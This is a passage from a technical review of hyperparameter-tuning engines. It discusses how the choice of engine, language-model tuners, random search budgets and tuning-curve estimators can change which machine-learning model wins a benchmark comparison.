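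Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and all of the top 20 used surrogate models. HEBO won with a score of 93.5. Random search scored 75.8 and would have needed about 15,500 trials to match HEBO. The size of such a lead depends on the set-up. When *tidyHEBO* (2026) reran HEBO on the 108 public tasks, one trial at a time, HEBO scored 93.3 and random search scored 86.7.

These scores are averages over many problems, so a high one does not show that an engine works equally well for all models. The engine TuRBO, for example, fits a Gaussian process only to the region around its best configuration, then moves and resizes that region during the search. With its default settings it averaged 88.9, slightly more than the 88.1 of Scikit-Optimize, which uses an ordinary Gaussian process. But TuRBO's median score was 98.9, so it usually did extremely well and sometimes failed badly.

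TuRBO's failures were more common with some models than with others. A team from NVIDIA took half of its suggestions from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize, and scored 92.9. When Turner and colleagues split the scores by model, TuRBO's median was often close to the combination's, but its 25th percentile was much lower for decision trees, random forests and the lasso, a kind of linear model. A study that chose TuRBO for its high average would have run a greater risk of tuning these three models badly.

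That is direct evidence that a tuning engine can suit some models better than others, but it doesn't show that any ranking would have changed. The organisers measured validation performance and rescaled it separately for each problem, so a low score can mean only a small loss of accuracy, especially for a random forest.

All of the top ten teams combined several surrogates, acquisition functions or whole engines. Turner and colleagues suggest that this helps when a single method makes little progress on a problem. If so, combining engines could make tuning more even across models as well as better on average.

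The results did not always match the reasoning about surfaces in the previous sections. TPE handles categorical hyperparameters more naturally than a Gaussian process, and some of the challenge's problems had them. But Hyperopt, a TPE engine, scored only 82.4 with its default settings, behind every Gaussian-process engine that the organisers ran with default settings.

### Tuners driven by language models

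In the challenge's final test, the organisers replaced the names of the hyperparameters with labels such as P1 and P2. They later reran the engines with the real names. Four teams' engines could start from values that had worked for hyperparameters with the same names in earlier problems, and these engines did much better in the rerun. Engines that ignored the names did about as well as before.

A language model already has this sort of knowledge from its training text. In a typical language-model tuner, each prompt describes the task, the search space and the results so far, and the language model proposes the next configuration.

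*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) compared its tuner, LLMTuna, with TPE from the popular tuning library Optuna at tuning the training of a small language model. Both tuners had the same search space and starting configuration. The score was in bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so lower was better. LLMTuna reached 0.9780 on its tenth trial, while TPE reached its best score, 0.9808, on its 22nd of 30 trials.

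The comparison covered only one training set-up, and LLMTuna had more information than TPE. Its prompt included a summary of the training code and the researchers' advice that three of the hyperparameters mattered most, while TPE had only the scores and the search space. The result suggests that the extra information helps, but not that a language model searches better than TPE when both have the same information.

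Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite order. They ran each of nine tuners three times, for 24 hours each time. In a fixed search space, TPE averaged 0.9768 bits per byte, the best tuner that relied only on a language model averaged 0.9862, and random search averaged 0.9873. A hybrid, in which a language model revised some of CMA-ES's proposals, did best, with 0.9739. Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement, including that Ferreira and colleagues used a smaller language model for most of their tuners and allowed hundreds of trials instead of 30.

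A tuner's head start can also come from something other than its language model. Rodrigues and colleagues tested a language-model tuner on eight tabular data sets. Its first trial was a fixed default configuration of a random forest, which the program ran before querying the language model. After one trial, the tuner's average accuracy was 88.7 per cent, against 83.7 for random search. Over the next 11 trials, the language model's proposals added 0.4 percentage points to the validation accuracy and nothing to the test accuracy. When random search started from the same default, it caught up by the fifth trial.

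### Could published knowledge favour well-known models?

Thousands of tutorials discuss good settings for a random forest, while a model that came out last month may be described only in its own paper. A language-model tuner might therefore start tuning the forest close to its best configuration and the new model far from it. The new model would have a larger shortfall, and the comparison would favour the established one. This is only a hypothesis, since none of the studies described here compares the shortfalls of well-documented and little-documented models.

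There is good evidence that these tuners use knowledge about the task. When Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (2025) removed the task description and the hyperparameter names from a tuner's prompts in *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization*, the language model's predictions of validation scores became clearly worse. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) reports that informative names and descriptions improved results, especially early in the search.

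This advantage may fade as the search goes on. *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) reports an experiment in which more detailed prompts helped in the first two steps but made no difference by the tenth. If that is typical, any bias towards well-known models would be largest in studies that run only a few tuning steps.

A tuner's prior knowledge can also limit its search. On one of Rodrigues and colleagues' data sets, the language-model tuner kept proposing configurations close to its starting point and reached a test accuracy of 73.3 per cent, while random search reached 82.4. Even with 40 trials, the tuner found nothing better. The same problem could put a model at a disadvantage if its best settings are unconventional.

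The closest evidence on unfamiliar subjects comes from programming. Redko and colleagues had language models write and improve programs for graphics processors in CUDA, a common language, and TVM IR, a rare one. Over several rounds of feedback, the number of working programs generally rose for CUDA and fell for TVM IR. For unusually small inputs, a conventional search method beat the language models on about 70 per cent of the programs. Tuning a model is simpler than writing a program in a rare language, so the effect on tuning may be smaller.

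Other results suggest that the knowledge carries over to new problems. *HapBO* (2026) describes a tuner that adds a language model's knowledge to Bayesian optimisation. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers built a new benchmark that the language model could not have seen, and their tuner still did best. But the new benchmark still used a familiar model, a convolutional neural network, which is one of the best-documented kinds.

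The same limitation applies to *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection* (Attia El Hili, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), which Kégl co-wrote. A language model chose configurations for 22 public data-science competitions from four well-known kinds of model, with no trials to learn from. Its entries beat 70.4 per cent of human submissions on average. The best conventional search with the same number of training runs beat 65.7 per cent, and configurations picked at random from those that had done well on other data sets beat 70.0 per cent. The language model's knowledge was therefore about as useful as a collection of good defaults, which a new model would not yet have. The researchers say they still need to test a wider range of models.

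The hypothesis could matter in Stern and colleagues' own research. They used LLMTuna to tune both ordinary language-model training and "pre-pretraining", a less common method that trains on other data, often artificial, before ordinary text. With equal computation, pre-pretraining never did better on their main measure. If LLMTuna's language model had more information about ordinary training, better tuning could account for part of that result. But LLMTuna beat TPE on a pre-pretraining set-up, so it was evidently able to tune the less common method. The researchers did not run TPE on ordinary training. Doing so would show whether the gap between the two training methods changes with the tuner.

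## How often does changing the tuning engine change the winner?

To measure this, researchers have to tune several models with several engines on the same data and check whether the same model wins each time. Kégl did this with eleven engines and found that switching from one to another changed the winner in about 4.3 per cent of comparisons. That average includes many comparisons that one model wins easily, so the winner is probably more likely to change when two models are close.

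### Eleven engines and five models

Kégl took the engines from Ray Tune, a software library that lets users run many tuning engines in the same way. He copied their settings from the examples in the library's documentation and did not consult their developers, because he wanted to know what a data scientist with no special knowledge of tuning would get. He tested them on five data sets, each with two classes to predict, and five model set-ups:

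| Model | Hyperparameters tuned | Configurations in the grid (N) | Smallest budget (trials) | Average best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, two settings | Leaves per tree, number of trees | 63 | 8 | 0.8496 |
| Random forest, three settings | The same, plus the share of input variables considered at each split | 252 | 16 | 0.8503 |
| XGBoost (a popular gradient-boosting program) | Learning rate, tree depth, number of trees | 315 | 18 | 0.8553 |
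| SVM | C, gamma | 110 | 10 | 0.822 |
| Neural network | Layer sizes, learning rate, number of batches, training length | 135 | 12 | 0.8248 |

Every engine tuned each model with budgets of one, two and three times the square root of N. For XGBoost, that meant about 18, 36 and 54 trials.

Training a new model for every trial of every engine would have taken far too long, so Kégl trained all 875 configurations on each data set in advance and stored the scores. He used ten different splits of each data set into training and validation data. When an engine proposed a configuration, the program looked up its scores. This let him repeat each search 100 times for one of his two measures and 25 times for the other.

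Because the scores are stored, two engines that select the same configuration get exactly the same score. Switching engines can therefore change the winner only if they select different configurations.

### How the engines were scored

The first measure is the probability that an engine does better than random search. It rewards an engine for trying good configurations early. A search of L trials gets the total

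Σ 1 / log₂(t + 1), for t from 1 to L,

counting only the trials t whose configuration is among the best 10 per cent of the grid. In the smaller forest grid, that means the six best of 63 configurations. A search that finds one of them on its first trial and no others gets 1. A search that finds two, on its third and seventh trials, gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83. Kégl compared each total with those of 100,000 random searches of the same length. The share of random searches that the engine beat is the estimated probability, and 50 per cent means it was no better than random.

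An engine can beat random search often but only by a little, so the second measure, the improvement degree, looks at the size of the gain:

improvement degree = 100 × (engine's AUC − random search's AUC) / (full grid's AUC − random search's AUC).

Random search's AUC here is its expected result with the same number of trials. If random search reaches 0.840, the full grid 0.850 and the engine 0.846, the improvement degree is 60, which means the engine achieved 60 per cent of the possible gain over random search. To combine several data sets, Kégl divided the total gain by the total possible gain, so data sets with more room for improvement count for more.

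The overall score gives the two measures equal weight:

overall score = (probability in per cent − 50) + improvement degree / 2.

Averaged over the three budgets, a score of 0 means no better than random search. The maximum is 100, unless the full grid overfits.

### Engines that suit some models better than others

HEBO, BlendSearch and AX did clearly better than the other engines. They performed as well as random search with a third to a half as many trials. The table gives the overall scores for each engine and model.

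| Engine | All models | Forest, two settings | Forest, three settings | XGBoost | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEBO | 46 | 49 | 60 | 45 | 48 | 30 |
| BlendSearch | 45 | 48 | 37 | 71 | 46 | 21 |
| AX | 44 | 75 | 81 | 39 | 31 | 3 |
| SkOpt | 23 | 15 | 45 | 26 | 13 | 19 |
| Hyperopt | 18 | −1 | 36 | 32 | 18 | 0 |
| Optuna | 11 | 11 | 31 | 14 | −4 | 4 |
| BayesOpt | 6 | 34 | 67 | 73 | −44 | −93 |
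| Nevergrad | 5 | −24 | 23 | 0 | 44 | −30 |
| BOHB | 0 | 7 | −7 | −5 | 1 | 4 |
| CFO | −7 | −15 | −11 | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| ZOOpt | −43 | −22 | −26 | −65 | −26 | −73 |

BayesOpt, the plain Gaussian-process engine, had an average rank of 6, slightly better than random search, but it was the best engine for XGBoost and the worst for the SVM and the neural network. Nevergrad was third best for the SVM but last for the smaller forest. AX was the best engine for both forests but hardly better than random search for the neural network.

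In a comparison of XGBoost with the SVM, using BayesOpt would therefore favour XGBoost, and using Nevergrad would favour the SVM. The choice might not change the winner, though, because XGBoost's average best AUC is 0.033 higher than the SVM's, which is a large gap for better tuning to close.

The very low scores may also make the engines look worse than they are. BayesOpt's improvement degree on the neural network was −64 with the smallest budget, −206 with the middle one and −282 with the largest, but its results did not necessarily get worse. Suppose an engine gets stuck at an AUC of 0.838 and the full grid reaches 0.850. If random search reaches 0.840 with a small budget, the engine's improvement degree is −20. If random search reaches 0.846 with a larger budget, the same AUC of 0.838 gives −200. This probably explains why ZOOpt's average improvement degree fell from −5 to −217 as the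 budget grew, since it tends to stop exploring after a small part of its budget.

Equal scores in the table don't guarantee equal treatment either, because Kégl rescaled the results for each model, much as the organisers of the 2020 challenge did for each problem. Of the three best engines, HEBO has the most even scores, but its shortfalls in AUC could still differ between models. The published tables don't give the AUC each engine reached.

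### What the 4.3 per cent counts

The inversion count is based on actual winners instead of rescaled scores. Each comparison involves two models, two engines and one data set, and counts as an inversion if the winning model changes with the engine. Kégl found inversions in about 4.3 per cent of 8,250 such comparisons, or roughly 355.

Five models make 10 pairs and eleven engines make 55, so five data sets give

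10 × 55 × 5 = 2,750 comparisons.

The reported total is exactly three times as large. The extra factor is presumably the three budgets, although Kégl does not say so.

The 4.3 per cent is the chance that two engines picked at random give different winners for the same contest. A reader of a benchmark may care more about whether any other engine would have given a different winner, which happens more often. If the budget factor is right, there were 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 contests, each run with all eleven engines. A contest produces 10 inversions among its 55 engine pairs if one engine differs from the other ten, and 30 if the engines split five against six, the most even split possible. The 355 inversions must therefore have come from at least 12 contests and at most about 35, so the winner depended on the engine in between 8 and 23 per cent of contests. This assumes that each engine had a single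 winner per contest, based on its average over the repeated searches.

### Close contests and easy ones

The average best AUCs in the first table fall into two groups about 0.025 apart. The two forests and XGBoost are within 0.006 of one another, and the SVM and the neural network are within 0.003 of each other. Six of the ten model pairs have one member in each group, and changing the engine would rarely reverse such a large gap. If all the inversions came from the other four pairs, their inversion rate would be almost 11 per cent. The true rate is uncertain because Kégl does not break the inversions down by pair and the gaps on single data sets may differ from the averages.

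The two random forests are one of the close pairs, with average best AUCs that differ by only 0.0007. They are the same learning algorithm with slightly different search spaces, so an inversion between them is weak evidence about comparisons of different models. This pair accounts for 825 of the 8,250 comparisons. If a fifth of those were inversions, they would make up almost half of all inversions.

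Chance probably caused some inversions too, because most engines make random choices during the search and even an average over 25 searches varies somewhat. One could measure this by running the same engine twice with different random seeds and counting how often the winner changes. If it changed in 2 per cent of comparisons, chance alone could explain about half of the 4.3 per cent. Kégl does not report such a test.

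Some engines might also have done better with different settings. Kégl suspects that BOHB's defaults did not suit his experiment and that the version of Nevergrad recommended in the documentation was not the best choice. Hyperopt's developers had tuned it for image-recognition programs with many hyperparameters. The coarse grids also put some of the weaker engines at a disadvantage. In preliminary tests with finer grids, some of these engines improved compared with random search, although the best overall results did not improve. It is hard to know how a finer grid would change the inversion rate. Weak engines would do better, which should reduce inversions, but two engines would also choose the same configuration less often, which could increase them.

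The experiment is from 2023, so newer versions of the engines may behave differently. Kégl worked at Huawei, which developed HEBO, the top-ranked engine. This affiliation matters little for the ranking, because HEBO had already won the 2020 black-box optimisation challenge, which other people ran, and it finished only one point ahead of Microsoft's BlendSearch here. It matters even less for the inversion rate, which does not depend on which engine is best.

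All five data sets were tables with two classes to predict, and training and validation together used only 5,000 examples. Kégl got similar results with 1,000 training examples and expects them to hold for larger samples. That seems plausible for similar problems, but we can't infer much from these results about large neural networks or tasks where a single training run can fail completely.

### Seven search methods for recommender systems

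In *Towards Fair and Rigorous Evaluations* (2024), Fang, Feng and colleagues tuned six recommender models with seven engines on three data sets. They repeated each experiment three times, and most engines tried 20 configurations per model. Two of the engines, Hyperband and BOHB, save time by training many configurations briefly and continuing only with the promising ones. Hyperband chooses new configurations at random, while BOHB uses earlier results to choose them.

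Only ItemKNN and NGCF came first on the music data set LastFM. ItemKNN recommends items similar to those a user already likes, and its only hyperparameter is the number of similar items to consider. NGCF is a neural network that works on the graph of links between users and items, and it has seven hyperparameters. On the film data set MovieLens 1M, the winner was always either FM, an extension of matrix factorisation with four hyperparameters, or NeuMF, a neural network with seven. The scores below are NDCG@5, which measures how well a model's top five recommendations match what the user chose, with more credit for matches near the top.

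| Engine | ItemKNN (LastFM) | NGCF (LastFM) | FM (MovieLens) | NeuMF (MovieLens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.819 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| TPE | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
| SMAC | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.654 | 0.536 |
| Gaussian process | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.645 | 0.635 |
| Hyperband | 0.817 | 0.834 | 0.642 | 0.645 |
| BOHB | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.640 | 0.649 |

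NGCF comes first on LastFM with four engines and ItemKNN with the other three. On MovieLens the split is again four to three, in favour of FM. Counting inversions across all six models as Kégl does gives 18 in 315 comparisons on LastFM and 40 in 315 on MovieLens, or about 9 per cent overall, which is twice his figure.

In both contests, the engine mainly affected the neural network. NGCF's score varied by 0.078 between engines, while ItemKNN's varied by only 0.005, since 20 trials are plenty to tune its one hyperparameter. The Gaussian-process engine could not tune categorical hyperparameters, which put it at a disadvantage with the two neural networks because both had one, the batch size.

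However, much of this variation may be due to chance. NGCF's lead with Hyperband is 0.017, several times the deviation of 0.003 to 0.004 between repeats. ItemKNN's leads are all less clear. With TPE it led by 0.002 while NGCF's score had a deviation of 0.007, and with the Gaussian process both the lead and the deviation were about 0.06. NeuMF's poor average with simulated annealing, 0.528, had a deviation of 0.159. Two normal runs near 0.64 and one failed run near 0.30 would produce those numbers, and with only three repeats, one such failure can decide which model wins.

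The measure can change the winner too. Fang and colleagues also report the hit rate, which ignores the order of the five recommendations. By hit rate, NGCF beat ItemKNN on LastFM with every engine except the Gaussian process. The budgets were also somewhat unequal, because Hyperband and BOHB tried more configurations in total than the other engines. This may explain why BOHB did well here but was no better than random search in Kégl's experiment, where every trial returned a complete result and stopping early had no benefit.

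A larger recommender study, *Where Do We Go From Here?* (Schnabel, 2022), compared grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation across twelve models and ten data sets, with 50 trials each. Bayesian optimisation improved fastest, random search ended up with similar scores, and grid search did worst. These results are averages over all models and data sets, so they cannot show whether changing the engine changes the winner. An engine that helped half of the models and harmed the other half could have the same average as one that affected them all equally.

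Schnabel shows how easily the winner can change when the engine stays the same. On MovieLens 1M, ItemKNN lost to UserKNN, which finds similar users instead of similar items, by 0.428 to 0.457 on one split of the data, but won by 0.452 to 0.446 on another. Over five splits, UserKNN won three times and ItemKNN twice. Unless all the engines get the same splits, as they did in Kégl's study, some of the inversions counted between engines will come from the data rather than the engines.

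### Different winners in a small tabular study

Dasgupta and Sen (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Hyperparameter Tuning Methods*, report what looks like a far higher rate of inversions. They tuned six models on four data sets, with 100 trials of each of three engines: TPE, random search and a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the best configurations found so far. These models came first:

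| Data set | TPE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use in a steel plant | Gradient boosting | XGBoost | LightGBM |
| Gas-turbine emissions | XGBoost | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
| Adult income | Gradient boosting | LightGBM | XGBoost |
| Dry beans | XGBoost | XGBoost | XGBoost and AdaBoost (tie) |

On three of the four data sets, a different model won under each engine. The scores were close because four of the six models were forms of boosting, including LightGBM, another gradient-boosting program. On the income data, the winner led the next model by between 0.001 and 0.004 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true classes. Dasgupta and Sen do not report repeated searches, so chance could explain leads of this size.

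The steel-plant results have larger gaps, but they show signs of mistakes. Ridge regression, a linear model with one hyperparameter, has an error of 3.895 with TPE and about 8.8 with the other two engines. Any reasonable search should come close to the best value of a single hyperparameter in 100 trials, so a difference this large is hard to believe. The genetic algorithm and random search also have identical errors for three of the six models, which is unlikely for separate searches over continuous ranges. The study illustrates what an inversion can look like in practice, but it is weak evidence about how often inversions happen.

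### Newer experiments that leave the inversions uncounted

Some newer studies have run several engines on several models but haven't published the results needed to count inversions. *Methodology for Comparing Machine Learning Algorithms for Survival Analysis* (Cardoso, Angelo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that predict how long patients with colorectal cancer will live, using records of almost 45,000 people in Brazil. The researchers tuned each model with random search, TPE and CMA-ES, trying 150 configurations with each engine, and kept whichever engine worked best for that model.

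A version of XGBoost won with a concordance index of 0.7618, and another gradient-boosting model came second with 0.7588. The index is roughly the share of pairs of patients whose survival times the model puts in the right order. Cardoso and colleagues report only each model's result with its best engine, so readers cannot tell whether using a single engine for all six models would have reversed this 0.003 gap. Using each model's best engine does prevent a model from being held back by a shared engine that suits it poorly.

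Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, had more suitable data. They analysed searches in which random search, HEBO and a newer version of SMAC each tuned four models: XGBoost, CatBoost (another gradient-boosting program), a neural network and the elastic net. The searches covered ten data sets and three sample sizes, with ten repeats. They compared test regret, the difference in test AUC between the configuration a search selected and the best one it had tried. Test regret was 0.0021 lower with HEBO than with random search, but only 0.0003 lower with SMAC, a difference that could easily be chance.

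These are average effects across the four models. Schneider and colleagues left out the terms that would let an engine's effect differ between models, to keep their statistical model simple. Test regret also misses part of the shortfall, because a search that never finds a good configuration can still have low regret if it picks the best of the poor ones it tried. The search records are public, though, so another researcher could count inversions from them without training anything.

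The records come from Nagler and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*. Their main experiment tested what happens if each trial uses a fresh split into training and validation data, so that no configuration can win just because it suits one split. HEBO and SMAC generally beat random search on test data, but their lead shrank when the splits changed between trials. Nagler and colleagues suggest that the choice of engine may affect the final result less than decisions such as whether to change the splits. If so, the inversion rate may also depend on how a study validates its configurations, and the choice of engine would be a greater concern in studies that rely on one small validation set.

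### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, for instance by playing a game and receiving points. Results depend strongly on hyperparameters, so an unsuitable engine could make them much worse. But many experiments with tuning engines use only one learning algorithm. *ULTHO* (2025) introduces a new tuning method and compares it with random search, SMAC and several others, always using the popular algorithm PPO. An experiment like this can rank the engines, but it can't show whether changing the engine would change how PPO ranks against another algorithm.

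In *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) describe a general problem in the field, which is that researchers often test a tuning method on a single algorithm or type of task, each with a different search space. To build their benchmark, which covers the algorithms PPO, DQN and SAC, they ran 256 configurations of each algorithm on every task it could handle, with ten random seeds per configuration, and published the results. Stored scores like these could support a look-up experiment like Kégl's, at least for engines that can choose from a fixed list of configurations.

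Such an experiment could still compare only some pairs of algorithms. DQN works only where the program chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as the buttons on a game controller, and SAC only where actions vary continuously, such as the force on a robot's joint. PPO works with both, so it can be compared with DQN on 13 of the benchmark's tasks and with SAC on the other eight, but no task allows a comparison of DQN with SAC.

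### Three different recommendations

The studies that compared engines give conflicting advice. Schnabel advises against grid search and recommends Bayesian optimisation, with random search only for researchers who need to run many trials in parallel. Fang and colleagues recommend simulated annealing or TPE for the four simpler recommender models, and Hyperband or BOHB for the two neural networks. They advise against random search because they found it less reliable.

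Both recommendations aim to get the best performance out of each model. Kégl also recommends his three best engines to someone who simply wants a well-tuned model. For studies that compare models, he advises using a full grid search or random search. He argues that random search will add noise to the statistical tests but will not bias them.

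## Does random search treat all models alike?

Random search fits no surrogate model, so it makes no assumption about the response surface that could suit one model better than another. This supports Kégl's claim that it adds no bias. However, a random search with few trials is more likely to find a good configuration for a model that has many than for one that has few. Repeating the study does not remove this advantage. If the aim is to compare models at their best, random search is therefore biased towards models that are easy to tune.

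### How the number of trials can decide the winner

Suppose 10 per cent of model A's configurations score 0.90 and the rest score 0.80, while every configuration of model B scores 0.86. A thorough search would put A ahead by 0.04. Each random trial of A has a 90 per cent chance of missing the good configurations, so n trials all miss them with probability 0.9ⁿ. A's expected best score after n trials is

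0.90 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 0.80 × 0.9ⁿ = 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Trials per model | A's expected best score | B's score | Share of studies that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.860 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.841 | 0.860 | 41% |
| 6 | 0.847 | 0.860 | 47% |
| 7 | 0.852 | 0.860 | 52% |
| 8 | 0.857 | 0.860 | 57% |
| 9 | 0.861 | 0.860 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.888 | 0.860 | 88% |

B has the higher expected score with up to 8 trials, and A does with 9 or more. But A beats B in more than half of single studies with 7 or more trials. With 7 or 8 trials, A therefore wins slightly more often than B but has a lower expected score, because it wins by 0.04 and loses by 0.06.

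B's tuning shortfall is always zero, while A's averages 0.10 × 0.9ⁿ after n trials. The rarer A's good configurations are, the more slowly its shortfall shrinks. If only 1 per cent of A's configurations scored 0.90, B would have the higher expected score in searches of up to 91 trials.

### Is this noise or bias?

Averaging over many data sets reduces the noise but not A's disadvantage. Suppose a benchmark has 100 data sets on which A and B both behave as in the example, and each model gets five trials per data set. A's average score will be about 0.019 below B's, with a standard error of about 0.005. A researcher who ran a statistical test would conclude with great confidence that B is the better model, and adding data sets would make that conclusion look more certain.

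Whether this counts as bias depends on what the study is trying to estimate. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) counts the search as part of what a benchmark measures, as Bouthillier and colleagues do. By that definition, B with five random trials is better than A with five random trials, the benchmark measures the difference without bias, and Kégl's claim is correct. The bias appears when a reader takes the result as a comparison of A and B under a thorough search.

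### What random search does equalise

Random search treats all models alike in one respect. If a model's configurations are ranked from worst to best, each random trial is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so for any model the chance that the best of n trials falls in the bottom fraction u is uⁿ. Provided there are no ties, the best of n trials ranks, on average, above a fraction n / (n + 1) of the model's configurations. After 20 trials, this is about 95 per cent for a random forest, an SVM or a neural network.

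Models differ in how far their 95th-percentile configuration scores below their best one. If the gap is 0.001, 20 trials of random search are plenty. If it is 0.03, the same 20 trials leave a shortfall that could easily change which model ranks first.

The ranking also depends on how the search draws its configurations. Suppose the learning rate can be anywhere between 0.0001 and 1. If the search draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of its trials will have a learning rate below 0.001. If it draws evenly on a linear scale, fewer than one in a thousand will. The linear search is therefore almost useless for a model that needs a learning rate that small, even though both searches are random.

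### How quickly the shortfall shrinks

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derived a formula for how common near-best configurations are. Close to the best configuration, the loss usually rises with the square of the distance, like the sides of a bowl. Leaving out the random variation between training runs, the chance that a random trial comes within s of the lowest possible loss is then

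P(shortfall ≤ s) = (s / w)^(γ/2).

Here w describes the spread of the losses, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, which is usually smaller than the number tuned because some hyperparameters hardly affect the result.

The typical shortfall after n trials follows from this. If we set the probability that all n trials miss by more than s to one half, we get

median shortfall ≈ w × (0.69 / n)^(2/γ).

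Doubling the number of trials cuts the shortfall by 75 per cent when γ is 1, by 50 per cent when γ is 2, and by 29 per cent when γ is 4. If two models both have w = 0.10, but one has γ = 2 and the other has γ = 4, their median shortfalls are about 0.003 and 0.019 after 20 trials, and about 0.001 and 0.009 after 80. The first model therefore keeps a clear advantage even with four times as many trials.

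To test the theory, Lourie and colleagues trained three image-recognition networks of different generations, AlexNet, ResNet18 and ConvNext, with about 500 random configurations each. All three had the same search space of seven hyperparameters, and the effective number of hyperparameters was 2 for each network. It was 1 for two versions of the language network DeBERTa, which shared a search space of five hyperparameters. The researchers conclude that the effective number seems to depend more on the search space than on the network.

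If so, random search is fairer to closely related networks than to models of different kinds. The shortfalls of networks with the same search space and γ will shrink at the same rate, although they may differ in size because w differs. A random forest and an SVM have different hyperparameters, so there is no reason to expect their shortfalls to shrink at the same rate. The experiments covered only neural networks, so they don't show how much the rates differ between kinds of model.

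A random search typically needs only a few trials to reach the region where the formula fits well, which contained 18 per cent of the random configurations for AlexNet, 36 per cent for ResNet18 and 20 per cent for ConvNext. The researchers chose the boundary of this region by looking at how well the curves matched, so where it begins is partly a matter of judgement.

### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots the best score a model is expected to reach against the number of trials, n. In the example, A's curve is 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.9ⁿ, B's is flat at 0.86, and they cross between 8 and 9 trials. For real models, nobody knows the share of good configurations in advance, but *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) explains how to estimate the whole curve from a single random search.

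Say a researcher has recorded m trials and sorted their scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to vₘ. If V is the score of one random trial, the best of n independent trials is at most v with probability

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ,

because all n trials must score v or less. The recorded trials provide an estimate of P(V ≤ v). Since j of the m scores are no higher than vⱼ, the estimate for vⱼ is j/m. Putting this into the formula for an expected value gives the plug-in estimator:

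plug-in estimate = Σ vⱼ × [ (j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ ], for j from 1 to m.

For example, take four recorded scores of 0.70, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.90. For a budget of two trials, their weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 0.850.

This calculation requires no extra training, but it works only if the trials are independent. In Bayesian optimisation, each configuration depends on the earlier results, so a researcher would have to repeat the whole search many times to estimate its curve.

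Dodge and colleagues used their method to compare logistic regression with a convolutional neural network at judging the sentiment of film-review sentences. They ran 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher expected accuracy for larger budgets. Researchers who ran 5 trials per model would probably have picked a different winner from researchers who ran 50, even though both groups used random search and gave the two models equal budgets.

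In another experiment, the best model changed twice as the tuning budget grew. The researchers compared three ways of representing words in the same classifier: fixed word vectors called GloVe, context-dependent vectors called ELMo, and ELMo vectors adjusted further during training. They measured the budget in computing time because the three take different amounts of time to train. GloVe was best below about two hours, unadjusted ELMo between about six hours and a day, and adjusted ELMo at larger budgets such as ten days. An earlier study had found that unadjusted ELMo was better than adjusted ELMo, but this was true only for a certain range of budgets.

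### Bias in the estimated curve

The plug-in estimator has a bias of its own. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that on average it is too low for any budget above one trial, unless all the scores are the same. It works as if the search could draw the same recorded trial twice, which wastes part of the budget. They proposed an unbiased estimator that averages the best score over every possible set of n different recorded trials:

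unbiased estimate = Σ vⱼ × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n), for j from n to m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With the four scores above and a budget of two, there are six possible pairs. The best score is 0.90 in three of them, 0.84 in two and 0.80 in one, so the estimate is 0.863, compared with 0.850 for the plug-in estimator.

The plug-in estimator's bias can hurt some models more than others. Suppose a researcher records ten trials each of models A and B from the first example and uses them to estimate each model's expected score for a budget of nine trials. The true expected scores are 0.861 for A and 0.860 for B. The plug-in estimate is correct for B, because all of B's scores are the same, but it averages only 0.847 for A. This bias adds to the disadvantage A already has because its good configurations are rare.

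Tang and colleagues found a similar case in simulations based on real searches. They compared a simple neural network with an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, at classifying news articles. The LSTM was harder to tune but better in the end. With 25 recorded trials, the average plug-in estimate wrongly put the simple network ahead at budgets of 20 to 25.

However, removing the bias makes the estimate noisier. Two years after introducing the plug-in estimator, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared both estimators with a third that is even more biased than the plug-in. In their simulations, the plug-in estimator had the lowest mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise. They then repeatedly drew 15 to 30 trials of each of two text classifiers from a pool of 100, and estimated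 each classifier's best score for that many trials. The unbiased estimator gave the worse classifier the higher estimate more often than the two biased ones did.

When the budget equals the number of recorded trials, the unbiased estimate is the best score observed, which most comparison studies use. This estimate depends on a single trial, while the plug-in estimate also gives some weight to the next-best scores. Dodge and colleagues recommend the plug-in estimator for this reason. But their test of wrong conclusions used only one pair of models, and the worse classifier did not lead at any budget. The plug-in estimator is riskier when the better model is harder to tune, as in the LSTM example.

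### How many trials a reliable curve needs

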